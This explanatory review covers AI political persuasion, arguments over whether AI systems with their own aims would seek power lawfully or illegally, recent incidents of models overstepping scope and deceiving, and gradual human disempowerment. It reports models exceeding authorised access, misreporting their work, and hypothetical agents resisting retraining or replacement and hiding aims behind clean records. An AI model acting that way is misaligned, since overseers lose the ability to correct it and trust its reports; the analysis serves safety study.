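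Getting people to act appears to be different from changing their opinions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments in which AI models asked British adults to sign real petitions with their own names and email addresses. The experiments involved 14,779 people, and the conversations raised signing by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. The approaches that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures, and the extra signatures came mainly from people who already sympathised. Signing a petition takes little effort, but an AI system that got existing supporters to act could affect politics without changing many minds.

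### Many users, few models

A slight bias can shift public opinion more than strong persuasion if everyone gets it from the same source. Suppose a million voters each ask a friend for advice, and each friend moves the voter's opinion by about five points in a random direction. These shifts nearly cancel out, so average opinion moves by about 5/√1,000,000, or 0.005 points. If the voters instead all ask one model, and it moves each of them one point in the same direction, average opinion moves by one point, which is 200 times as much.

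People also pass opinions on to one another. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) builds on a classic model in which everyone repeatedly adopts an average of their neighbours' opinions. Suppose everyone also gives 1% weight in each round to an AI system whose position never changes. The gap between average opinion and the system's position then shrinks by 1% a round and halves after 69 rounds. If people also give their original opinion 10% weight in every round, average opinion stops after moving only about 9% of the way towards the system's position.

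*GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026) found in simulations that even a neutral model influenced like-minded groups more than mixed ones, because it introduced a view that the like-minded groups lacked. Such influence could be healthy.

To shift public opinion, a model would have to lean the same way for most of its users, and the evidence that models do this is mixed. Tests have often placed language models to the left of centre. But *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) suggests that models may partly be giving the answers they infer the tester wants. Without information about who was asking, models picked the answer associated with Democrats as the one the person wanted 75% of the time, and the answer associated with Republicans 11% of the time. A model that adjusts to each user would reinforce opinions on both sides and leave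 the average about where it was, though it would still push users in one direction on questions where they have no opinion yet.

NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) reports that people use chatbots to choose candidates in minor races with little news coverage. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a Democrat in Los Angeles who wanted to keep a Republican, Spencer Pratt, out of the top two places in the mayoral primary. Claude advised voting for the incumbent, Karen Bass, over Nithya Raman, a council member. Claude therefore picked the candidate to serve the voter's own aim. Its advice may not have been the best, because if Bass was already sure of a place, a vote for Raman would have done more to keep Pratt out.

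### Persuasion outside the laboratory

A chatbot has far fewer chances to persuade people in everyday use than in an experiment. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), 3,160 American voters spent several months using an assistant that the researchers had built. For eight weeks, one group's assistant had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. This moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. Another group used an ordinary assistant and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations. The researchers estimated the two effects on a yes-or-no vote at about one and 21 percentage points, though the first could easily be zero.

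The assistant rarely had a chance to follow its secret instructions. It raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, even though the researchers had chosen a subject close to everyday worries about work and money and had added features to encourage economic questions. It never raised the subject with four in ten users in the group. Rarity does not explain the whole result, since the estimated effect on people who did receive the arguments was still only 0.068, and a passing remark seems to persuade much less than a long discussion.

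The experiment is the best evidence so far against large hidden effects, but it tested a restrained instruction on one subject, and the researchers did not train the models to be more persuasive. It is also better evidence about operators who want to steer users than about a model's unplanned bias, which could appear in every answer on every subject. Such a bias might affect many opinions slightly, and an experiment that measured only one of them would probably miss it.

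Few people currently ask chatbots about politics. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* found that politics made up about half a percent of US conversations with Claude in April and May 2026, and that only 3% of those ended in advice or a recommendation. The share of conversations about politics rose by about a fifth in states that held primaries. Velez and colleagues note that only about one conversation in 10,000 asked Claude for a voting recommendation in late September.

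Distrust of AI offers people limited protection against being persuaded by it. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* reports that AI-written messages moved opinions on policy by almost ten points, and that labelling them as AI-generated made no clear difference. A warning about bias works better. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) told some of their 2,144 American participants that ChatGPT was biased against their party, which reduced its persuasive effect on them by 28%.

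Users can also stop using an assistant that seems biased. In the stealth experiment, people rated the secretly instructed assistant as more biased and were less willing to keep using it or recommend it, although they did not use it noticeably less during the study. Cruder steering is easier to spot. In May 2025, when Grok started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball, users noticed almost at once, and its developer blamed an unauthorised change to its instructions. Competition gives developers a reason to avoid such episodes, and the effects of models that lean in different directions partly cancel out. But competition would do little about a lean that all the leading models shared, because users who switched would find it in the next model too.

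## Would an AI system with aims of its own stay within the law?

Unlike a political lean picked up by accident, a long-term aim of its own could lead an AI system to plan how to gain influence. Almost any such aim is easier to achieve with more money and authority, so the system would have a reason to gather them even if nobody had told it to. It might stay within the law for as long as that gave it a better chance of success than breaking it.

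### Why different aims call for the same means

Suppose training left the kitchen-equipment wholesaler's agent with an unintended aim, such as selling as many ovens as possible over the next thirty years. The agent would have reason to acquire cash, which buys stock, and to keep the owner from cancelling her subscription, since it could sell nothing after that. It would also have reason to avoid being retrained to pursue profit instead, because it would then sell fewer ovens. An agent that aimed to plant trees or prove theorems would have much the same reasons.

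Philosophers call this instrumental convergence. Nick Bostrom defined it in 2012 as the claim that some things would improve an agent's chances of achieving its goals "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), Thorstad argues that agents won't necessarily pursue something just because it would help them. Thorstad could use money for many things but would not rob a bank, even with no risk of getting caught, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too. For a catastrophe to happen, agents would have to go further still and pursue power to the point where humanity permanently loses its own.

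Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in instrumental convergence but doubts that it predicts much. Without knowing an agent's aim, we often can't tell which of two options would give it more power. For example, an agent that wants to sell ovens and one that wants to prove theorems would rank a warehouse and a patent differently. Instrumental convergence is therefore of little use in predicting what a shop's AI manager will do next week. It is more useful for predicting the behavior of a system with a realistic chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, because such power would serve almost any aim.

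### When obeying the law pays best

Suppose an AI system could break the law for a 5% chance at a prize worth 100 to it, an expected value of 5. Gradual lawful growth offers a 60% chance of a share worth 20, an expected value of 12, so the system does better by obeying the law. If it becomes capable enough to raise its chance of success at breaking the law above 12%, breaking the law has the higher expected value. At 30%, for example, the attempt is worth 30.

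The philosopher Joe Carlsmith adds other factors to this comparison in a 2025 essay on when AI systems would seek power. He gives the example of an employee deciding whether to hack her company's payment system. She has an even chance of getting $10 million, but would then have to live in hiding. Her choice depends on how much she wants the money on those terms, how content she is in her job, how much she dislikes lying and stealing, and how badly she wants to avoid getting caught. Each of these factors can also change an AI system's choice.

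| The system's situation | Value of breaking the law now | Value of patient lawful growth |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 5% × 100 = 5 | 60% × 20 = 12 |
| Stronger | 30% × 100 = 30 | 12 |
| Stronger, but a failed attempt costs it 40 | 30% × 100 − 70% × 40 = 2 | 12 |
| Stronger, but its aim is modest, so the prize is worth only 22 | 30% × 22 = 6.6 | 12 |
| Weak, and its developer may soon replace it | 5 | 12 ÷ 32 ≈ 0.4 |

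The last row assumes that lawful growth takes five years and that the developer has a 50% chance of replacing the system each year. The system then has a one in 32 chance of surviving to benefit, so an illegal attempt now looks better than waiting, even if it is unlikely to succeed, unless the system's successors would share its aim. Developers currently replace their models every few months. If today's models had far-reaching aims, some might therefore act early and clumsily, which would at least warn people.

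A system could also grow lawfully at first and use what it gained to break the law later. Suppose the lawful stage has a 60% chance of success, and the resources it brings would give the system a 30% chance of taking the prize of 100 illegally. This plan is worth 60% of 30, or 18, which is more than the 12 from staying lawful throughout. During the first stage, nobody could tell from the system's conduct which plan it was following. It might still stay lawful, because a system with more resources has more to lose. If its lawful share had grown to 40 and was secure, it would need a better than 40% chance of taking the prize to justify the risk. If it could get everything it wanted lawfully, it would never need to break the law, though people might be no better off.

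AI-run companies could have a strong incentive to obey the law even if they don't value it. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) point out that a company that harms someone may have to pay damages, which would take away resources its AI managers need to pursue their aims. They want to build on this incentive by letting AI-run companies hold property. The incentive works only while courts can find out what a company did and collect the money.

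Carlsmith distinguishes "rogue" behaviour, meaning the pursuit of power in harmful ways that nobody intended, from everything else. Rogue behaviour can be lawful. For example, the wholesaler's agent might keep its notes on suppliers in a form that no human buyer could use, to make itself harder to replace. Training an AI system to obey the law would not prevent this, and the agent would lose little if it failed, since the owner would probably just ask for better notes. Lawful means may therefore appeal to a system that seeks influence, even when they are slow.

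The classic argument that AI would seize power assumes a system so capable that it could do so easily and in many ways. Carlsmith explains that such a system need not worry about failing and can choose another method if it dislikes one. Even a slight preference for control would then be enough to motivate it. Without that assumption, anyone making the argument has to examine the system's options and motives in much more detail. Carlsmith finds it "disturbingly plausible" that one system could get so far ahead if progress were extremely fast, but expects other AI systems to be nearly as capable and to help keep it in check. That help is less reliable if the systems have similar aims. Copies of the same model, in particular, might all find at about the same time that breaking the law had become advantageous.

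### How training could favour patient systems

In the second half of *What failure looks like*, Christiano explains how AI systems might come to seek influence without anyone intending it. Developers train a model by trying many variations and keeping those that perform well. Some variations might pursue influence for its own sake. These would also perform well, because a model that does its job badly doesn't get used and so gains no influence. Selecting for performance would therefore not favor a model that only aims to do the job over one that seeks influence.

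Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce a model that seeks influence. Many more aims could lead a model to seek influence than would match what its developers intended. But training changes a model gradually, so the model may settle on roughly the right aim before it is sophisticated enough to gain anything by pretending to have it. Christiano considers it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default, and possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost every time even if developers tried hard to prevent it.

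Testing could make matters worse, because if developers give more responsibility to models that seem honest and helpful, seeming honest and helpful becomes the best way to gain influence. Early in the scenario, the AI systems seem to be doing ordinary business. They earn money for their owners and give sensible policy advice so that more people consult them. A few fail badly, for example when an automated company takes its customers' money and disappears. People learn to stop small failures, so they may never see a medium-sized one that would frighten them into a larger response.

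The systems' incentives change once society could no longer recover from many of them failing together. That point might come during a war or natural disaster, when one failure could set off others. Christiano also allows for a quiet version, in which officials give an order one day and the automated institution they supposedly run ignores it. Christiano adds that similar "bloodless revolutions" could happen if the systems operate legally, though the essay doesn't say how. Plausibly, people would already have handed over the relevant authority, much as the wholesaler's owner did.

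*Fitness-Seekers*, a recent paper from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes a version of this idea called a "deployment influence seeker". This is a model that aims to have developers select it for use, even if that means giving up reward in training. Such a model could behave very well for as long as good behaviour got it selected.

### Would AI systems have such aims?

To seek influence patiently, an AI system needs an aim that lasts for years and extends well beyond its current task. Carlsmith notes that many useful tasks are too short for gathering power to be worthwhile. A programming agent with ten minutes to fix a bug gains nothing from a plan to acquire more computers. But companies also want AI systems that can manage a pension or help a business grow over five years, and those jobs reward long-term planning. Long-term aims could also arise by accident, for example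 if a model trained to avoid harm came to count harm in the distant future. Carlsmith expects AI agents to become capable of this kind of planning by default, but is much less sure that seeking power would then be their best option.

Thorstad accepts that training will often produce slightly wrong aims, but sees no evidence that they will be wrong enough to threaten humanity. A system that valued green tea a little too highly would be misaligned but harmless. Many of the worrying examples come from very simple programs, whereas language models understand a great deal about morality. Thorstad asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was superintelligent and had to cure cancer as fast as possible, and whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It said no and gave sensible moral reasons.

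That answer shows that the model could identify what it ought to say, but it is weaker evidence of what a model would do. Anthropic reports that in a business test, Claude Fable 5 found reasons to take part in price-fixing, although it had earlier called the practice unethical. Thorstad's broader point still holds, because fixing prices to do well in a test is very different from trying to rule anyone.

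Tarsney's argument assumes that an agent always chooses whatever best serves a fixed set of preferences. Tarsney calls this a substantive assumption and doubts that sufficiently capable systems must behave this way. Current models don't seem to. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes their misalignment as "still somewhat incoherent", but says it increasingly resembles an effort to score well in training and tests. A model that aimed only for a high score might cheat, but it would have no obvious use for a growing company.

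### What recent models have done

The most serious recent evidence comes from security tests in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. Anthropic's partner had told the models they had no internet access, but had connected them by mistake. In its September 2026 assessment of four such incidents, Anthropic found that the models recklessly kept working on the assigned task even when this could cause harm, and that they interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on.

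Claude Mythos 5 behaved worst. It repeatedly stated that its surroundings were simulated, and Anthropic at first assumed the model believed this. When the company later reran parts of the incident with clearer signs that the setting was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based on the model's own statements.

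In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations.

OpenAI had trouble with similar behaviour. In September 2026 it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The company's head of safety systems said the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reports that it did worse than the previous model on two tests, one of staying within its authority and one of reporting what it had done.

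None of this shows a model patiently pursuing influence. In the four incidents, Anthropic found no aims beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempt to hide evidence. Recklessness is also a poor way to gain influence, and a model that wanted people to rely on it for years would have avoided the kind of conduct that led OpenAI to cancel a release. False reports are more worrying, because a model could use them to hide lawful influence-seeking as easily as a mistake, but Astra may only have been trying to make its work look better.

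The evidence also could not have revealed much patience in an AI system. The runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted about 10 to 34 hours. The company searched about 481 million transcripts for further cases and found none as severe, but the search started from signs of internet access, so it would have missed an agent that stayed within its permissions and slowly made itself harder to replace.

In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic claims that severe hidden misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely. It also lists the possibility that models recognise tests more often than it believes. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the argument for METR, an independent evaluator, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was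 low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review, though they say that they changed no conclusions at its request.

METR's main reason for reassurance is that models have limited ability, and this reason will weaken as models improve. Limited ability also keeps the chance of a successful crime at 5% in the comparison above.

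### Why good conduct is weak evidence

Good conduct says little about a system's aims if a system with bad aims would behave just as well. The size of the effect follows from Bayes' rule:

odds of a hidden aim after a clean record = odds before × (chance of a clean record with a hidden aim ÷ chance of one without)

Suppose the wholesaler's owner thinks there is a 10% chance that her agent has a hidden aim. Even a well-meaning agent makes mistakes, so an agent without a hidden aim would have a 98% chance of a year with no violations. A reckless agent with a hidden aim would have only a 20% chance, so one clean year would lower her estimate to about 2%. But a patient agent with a hidden aim might have a 93% chance. One clean year would then lower her estimate only to 9.5%, and ten clean years to about 6%, even if each year were an independent test. If the patient agent were as likely to have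 a clean year as an agent without a hidden aim, no number of clean years would change her estimate.

Clean records are still valuable because they mean nobody got hurt in the meantime and help rule out reckless systems. But developers also use test results to decide how to train the next model, which makes those results harder to interpret. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that there is no settled way to measure whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to tell whether training has just taught models to do well on the tests. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra repeatedly asked for human help in Andon Labs' business trial. It may have done so because it respected its limits or because it had learned that testers dislike overstepping.

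A better test would give the agent a task on which the two aims would lead to different actions. The wholesaler's owner could ask her agent to write a handbook that would let a new buyer take over its work. An agent that aimed only to help would write a good one, but an agent that aimed to stay would have a reason to leave things out. Someone who knew the trade would have to check the handbook, and an agent that aimed to stay might still write a good one if it suspected a test.

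Researchers can also look inside the model for evidence that doesn't depend on its outward behaviour. Anthropic tried this with Mythos 5 by analysing its internal activity during the incident. The results "weakly suggested" that some of the model's statements were inconsistent with its internal state, or more confident than that state indicated.

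## Could many small, lawful steps leave humans without control?

Humans could lose control of their institutions even if no AI system ever sought power. Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies, governments and consumers could bring this about through many separate decisions, each of them lawful and reasonable at the time. They call the process gradual disempowerment. Their argument runs as follows:

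1. Economies, governments and cultures have served people fairly well, partly because they needed people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and willing citizens.
2. AI could replace people in most of these roles.
3. Competition rewards the companies and countries that replace them.
4. People who lose influence in one area also lose some of their means of defending it in the others.
5. The losses could become impossible to reverse.

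People influence institutions openly when they vote or choose what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think the institutions' dependence on people may matter even more, and that it is easy to overlook because no society has ever existed without it. In October 1989, for example, the East German government had police and soldiers ready in Leipzig, but they did not fire on the tens of thousands of people who marched against it. A government with armed drones would not need the cooperation of police and soldiers. Ideologies have also depended on people, and one that harms its followers tends to die out as it loses them, but AI systems could keep spreading it.

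### Do governments look after people because they need them?

The closest thing to a test is the record of rentier states, which live largely on income from a resource such as oil and so depend less on taxing their citizens. Many have stayed poor or authoritarian despite this income, which economists call the resource curse. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) predict something similar for AI. They argue that governments and companies invest in people because people make them money or could threaten their power. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies would earn nothing extra by educating workers.

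One warning sign in The Intelligence Curse is a change in where a state gets its revenue. In 2022, company taxes made up 11.5% of the average revenue of OECD members, which are mostly rich countries. Oil provides about 30% of state revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia.

The evidence on oil is strongest for dictatorships. *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse* (Ross, 2013) reports that no authoritarian country with a high income from oil and gas had successfully become democratic since 1960. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) used data going back to 1800 and did not find that oil hindered democracy. *The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross, 2014) showed that the effect depends on the period. From 1940 to 1980, countries with and without significant oil became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without it became democratic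 at more than twice the rate of those with it.

Andersen and Ross attribute the change to the 1970s nationalisations of oil industries, which let governments collect money that foreign companies had kept. If they are right, an AI boom would free a government from depending on its citizens only if the government captured much of the profit. A country whose AI suppliers paid their taxes elsewhere would instead lose its wage taxes and gain little to replace them.

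Some direct evidence also suggests that taxation makes people watch their government. In a field experiment that Ross describes, people in an Indonesian district monitored officials more after a treatment based on taxation, but not after one based on windfall income. However, Ross calls the supporting cross-country statistics "somewhat fragile".

Oil has no clear effect on countries that are already democratic. Norway, Canada and Denmark have oil and are stable democracies. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil* notes that Latin American countries with oil have been more democratic on average than their neighbours. Norway had a working democracy and little corruption before it found oil, and it put its oil money into a fund worth more than $300,000 per citizen when Drago and Laine wrote.

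Norway's example is less reassuring about AI than about oil, because its government still gets about 70% of its revenue from sources other than oil and needs Norwegians to staff its schools, courts and army. An AI boom could weaken a government's reliance on its citizens in all these ways at once.

Dictatorships with similar oil wealth have also treated their people very differently. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each had resource income of slightly over $8,000 per person a year between 1995 and 2014. From 1971 to 2010, deaths among young children fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog attribute such differences to how much rulers feared a revolt, which gave some of them a reason to fund public services. Drago and Laine doubt that fear of revolt would protect people from a government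 with advanced AI, because surveillance and drones would leave it with less to fear.

### Could people still earn a living?

Workers have received around 60% of US national income for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Most people can influence what companies produce because they have wages to spend. If AI did their work, they would need another source of income to keep that influence.

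In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Barnett (2025) accepts that two centuries of automation have raised average wages. But earlier machines took over particular tasks, and people moved to others. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Barnett defines as technology that can substitute for human workers in all tasks, could also do any new work that appeared.

The usual reply relies on comparative advantage, the principle that people can gain from trading with someone who is better than they are at everything. The economist Noah Smith applies it to AI in Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*. Suppose an hour of computing can produce either a drug analysis worth $1,000 or ten sets of accounts, while a bookkeeper needs an hour for one set. The AI system is ten times as fast, but each set it prepares uses computing that could have produced $100 worth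 of drug analysis, so hiring the bookkeeper makes sense at any wage below $100 an hour.

This works only while computing is scarce. If it becomes so plentiful that its best remaining use is worth $10 an hour, a set of accounts costs $1, and nobody will pay the bookkeeper more than that. The bookkeeper still has a comparative advantage in accounts but can't earn a living from it. *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that the principle doesn't guarantee a decent wage or enough jobs for everyone who wants one. *What about the horses* adds that economists usually assume a fixed number of workers when they apply it. Horses benefited from the early railways, which made their work more productive, but lost out once engines could do the rest of their jobs.

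A simple model shows when wages could fall below subsistence. Suppose AI and human workers are interchangeable, the supply of land is fixed, and landowners receive 30% of all income. The wage is then proportional to

A ÷ N^0.3

where A is productivity and N is the total workforce, including AI, relative to today's. If AI makes the workforce a thousand times larger, N^0.3 is about 8, so wages fall by 87% unless productivity rises about eightfold. AI research might well achieve that. Total income from land would meanwhile rise 126-fold even without any gain in productivity, so landowners would become extremely rich while people who lived on wages might starve.

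Some jobs could survive because customers want a person to do them. In the interview *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), the economists Alex Imas of Google DeepMind and Phil Trammell of Epoch AI discuss this "relational sector" as something that might stay scarce. Live entertainment, sport and companionship are likely examples. But these jobs only provide a living if customers have money to spend. A hairdresser and a music teacher with no other income can't buy food just by paying each other. They also need a customer with outside income, such as a landowner. Drago and Laine similarly argue that parents may prefer human teachers, but that a government that doesn't need educated workers has less reason to pay those teachers.

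The competition that can make two careful firms drop human review also pushes them to replace staff. Tax and labour law add to the pressure, because an employer owes payroll taxes and a minimum wage for a bookkeeper but not for an AI agent. If students expect AI to take over bookkeeping, fewer will learn it even before that happens, and firms that would have preferred a person will struggle to find one.

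### From lost wages to looser rules

The claim that losses reinforce one another is easier to judge with an example. Suppose a country raises $100 billion a year, including $50 billion from taxes on wages and $12 billion from taxes on company profits. AI then takes over three-fifths of paid work, and revenue from wage taxes drops to $20 billion. The government makes up the difference by raising the total it collects from companies to $42 billion, most of it from a few that run AI systems.

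A general strike would once have cost the treasury almost $1 billion a week in wage taxes, but would now cost it less than $400 million. One large AI company could cost the treasury more by moving its data centres abroad. Ministers who worry about the budget therefore have more reason to listen to the company and less to listen to the strikers.

Parliament then reviews a law that requires a person to approve every loan refusal. Banks want the law repealed, and the unions that used to defend it have lost most of their members. Finance officials notice that it protects jobs but reduces taxable profits. Parliament relaxes the law, banks replace more staff, and revenue from wage taxes falls again. Nobody in this story breaks a law or wants people in general to lose power.

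Whether such a loop runs out of control depends on its strength. Let k be the number of further jobs that each lost job leads to through looser rules. An initial loss of x then grows to

x × (1 + k + k² + …) = x ÷ (1 − k)

if k is below 1. An initial loss of 10% of jobs becomes 20% when k is 0.5 and 50% when k is 0.8. If k is 1 or more, the losses continue until there are no jobs left to replace. Kulveit and colleagues give good reasons to think that k is above zero, but nobody has measured it, and many self-reinforcing processes fade out.

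The government could break the loop by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues warn that this would shift the burden from the economy to the state. People would keep their spending power, but they would depend on the government's support just when the government depended less on their work. This dependence doesn't have to end badly. Pensioners in rich democracies can't strike, and they pay little tax on wages, yet governments usually treat them well, in large part because they vote.

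### Would people put up with it?

Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity* that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes the problem worse. People who see their jobs disappear may organise, and governments may respond with tighter rules. This would lower k in the formula, or even make it negative if each lost job led to rules that saved other jobs.

History gives this objection some support. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to demand rules on AI. Jedlička notes that many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise. But the early machine-breakers had little lasting effect, so their example is better evidence that people will resist than that they will succeed.

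Countries may also take different paths. Jedlička expects the European Union's labour protections and China's tight party control to produce different results from the looser American approach, which makes a single, gradual loss of human control worldwide less likely. Early decisions can also last a very long time. Britain's Parliament chose a standard railway gauge in 1846, and trains there still use it. A rule that only humans may serve as judges could last just as long if a country adopted it before AI judges had influential supporters.

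Kulveit and colleagues expect countries that limit AI to grow more slowly, so the strongest economies could end up being those where people have the least power. They also consider revolt, but think an AI-run security force could predict and prevent it. Jedlička finds their treatment of conflict too brief, and proposes the term "social singularity" for a point at which the expectation of very advanced AI changes society enough to alter how the technology develops. Predicting that people will lose power could then help prevent that loss.

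Much depends on when people resist, because a strike or a mass refusal to cooperate is most effective while companies and governments still need them. An early backlash may stop the loop before it gets far, but once AI has replaced most workers and police, people will have lost their strongest means of pressure. Jedlička identifies forces that could change the outcome but doesn't estimate their strength, and accepts that some paths may still end in disempowerment. The critique therefore does more to weaken the claim that a slide is likely than the claim that it is possible.

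### Whose instructions would the AI systems follow?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that most people could lose influence this way but doubts that everyone would. If AI systems earn no wages, the income workers lose goes to owners of capital. Those owners, along with the leaders of governments and AI companies, could ask truthful AI systems whether they were about to lose power, and they would be few enough to coordinate. The essay's rough guess is that scenarios in which everyone loses power despite well-aligned AI are about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

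Kulveit replies that AI systems in a ministry or company will probably serve the institution instead of the person at its head. Britain still collects taxes in the king's name, but the king has no say in how the government spends them. This comparison has a weakness, because English kings did not lose their power quietly. Parliament fought a civil war against Charles I and had him executed, and James II fled the country in 1688. Still, Kulveit identifies a gap in the objection. An AI system that follows a tax office's rules perfectly is well aligned in one sense, but it may ignore what any particular official or taxpayer wants.

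Leaders might also see the problem and accept it. A chief executive could prefer 20 very profitable years to a safer arrangement whose benefits would go to someone else.

In the critical essay's stronger version of the argument, hundreds of companies sell slightly misaligned AI systems. Customers prefer assistants that flatter them and give them an advantage over other people, so the assistants play down long-term risks. People who worry about this use less AI and fall behind those who don't. This version works without an AI system that seeks power, but only if people keep choosing assistants that mislead them.

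The essay also suggests that people could respond to problems as they appear, with help from better AI. If that AI were well aligned, it could make later systems safer. In *Gradual disempowerment, shell games and flinches*, Kulveit complains that researchers often leave the problem to future AI or to another field. For example, an economist may expect governments to redistribute income, while a political scientist may expect prosperous citizens to hold governments accountable. Both could be right, but each relies on the part of society that the other worries about.

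Some economists worry about a narrower danger. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes a future in which AGI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions, but calls it a tail risk, meaning an unlikely outcome that would be very harmful.

### Three outcomes under one name

People could have less relative influence over the economy and still be better off. If the economy grew tenfold and the share that humans directed fell from 100% to 20%, they would command twice as many resources as before. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to Indigenous cultures in North America, some of which now produce more art and reach wider audiences than ever but have little influence over the countries around them. This outcome only requires AI-run activity to grow faster than activity that people direct, which could happen without anyone losing a vote or going hungry.

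**Loss of the ability to correct course.** Like the wholesaler's owner, people could keep formal powers that are too damaging to use. 80,000 Hours describes a company board that overrules its AI system and sees the share price collapse because the system had a much better strategy. That board can still change its mind. A whole society would lose the ability to correct course only if people also lost the skills to run things themselves and no other country kept enough of those skills to help. The change would have to reach courts, ministries and armies as well as companies.

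*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) suggests this could happen if visible crises keep taking staff and money away from long-term planning, until governments no longer have the experts they would need to rebuild it. In Sahoo's simulation, human capacity falls past the point of recovery within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 years with some standard safeguards. These estimates are weak evidence about the real world, because the simulation assumes that such a point exists. The mechanism is plausible, though, because a government that has dismissed its planners can't replace them in the middle of an emergency.

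**Physical harm.** Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI-run companies could outbid people for land and energy, and that this could even lead to human extinction. Suppose a household earns $30,000 a year and spends $4,500 on food. If competition for land made food ten times as expensive, the same food would cost $45,000. The household would go hungry only if its income failed to keep up, which is much less likely if it owns land or shares. Governments would also have to allow visible starvation, either because they no longer cared or because they could no longer control the companies. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* asks what incentive would be strong enough to stop food production against the wishes of everyone with money or office, and Kulveit and colleagues do not give a detailed answer.

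## Would ownership, votes and courts keep humans in charge?

The most direct reply to these worries is that people would still own nearly everything. AI systems could do the work while humans collected the profits, voted on the laws and relied on courts to protect their property. Barnett thinks AGI could push wages below subsistence but doesn't conclude that people would be poor. In an online discussion of the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, Barnett compared humanity to retirees, who live on savings, investments and pensions without working. Younger people could easily overpower retirees and take their savings, but the law protects retirees.

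In *Prefer Law to Values*, a 2009 post on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson compared living among far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in, where someone with few skills to offer mostly cares whether the locals respect property. He thought people would be safest if the robots used the same law to keep the peace among themselves.

*Life after work* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) makes the most detailed case that people could live on what they own and on government support after full automation. It argues that automation would multiply output, and that the income has to go to someone. Most families own a home or a pension fund, and even a small holding might grow enough to live on. Governments could support everyone else. Public social spending in rich countries has risen from less than 10% of national income in the early twentieth century to between 15 and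 35% now, and much of it goes to people who do little paid work. In Qatar, where migrants make up about 94% of the workforce, citizens can retire at 50 and receive a pension of at least $5,700 a month.

Barnett and colleagues calculate that if US output rose tenfold and tax revenue kept pace, the government could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay each adult more than $150,000 a year. The payments would cost about $40 trillion a year, more than the US economy produces today, so they depend on the growth happening and on governments choosing to share it. Barnett and colleagues accept that people who own almost nothing might lose out or even starve, but they consider this risk small in rich democracies. They wrote the essay for Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all work as soon as possible, so they have an interest in the conclusion.

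Qatar is a better example of citizens living well than of citizens staying in charge. Its citizens are rich, but an emir governs them and they don't elect the government. Qatar can also send a migrant worker home, whereas a country that ran entirely on AI could not easily stop using AI.

### Owning without deciding

The share of the economy people kept would depend on how fast their wealth grew compared with the economy as a whole. Suppose people own everything at the start and the economy then grows a hundredfold. The table shows the share they would keep if their wealth grew more slowly than the economy.

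| Growth rate of human wealth, compared with the whole economy's | Humans become richer by | Humans' final share |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 100 times | 100% |
| 90% of it | 63 times | 63% |
| 50% of it | 10 times | 10% |

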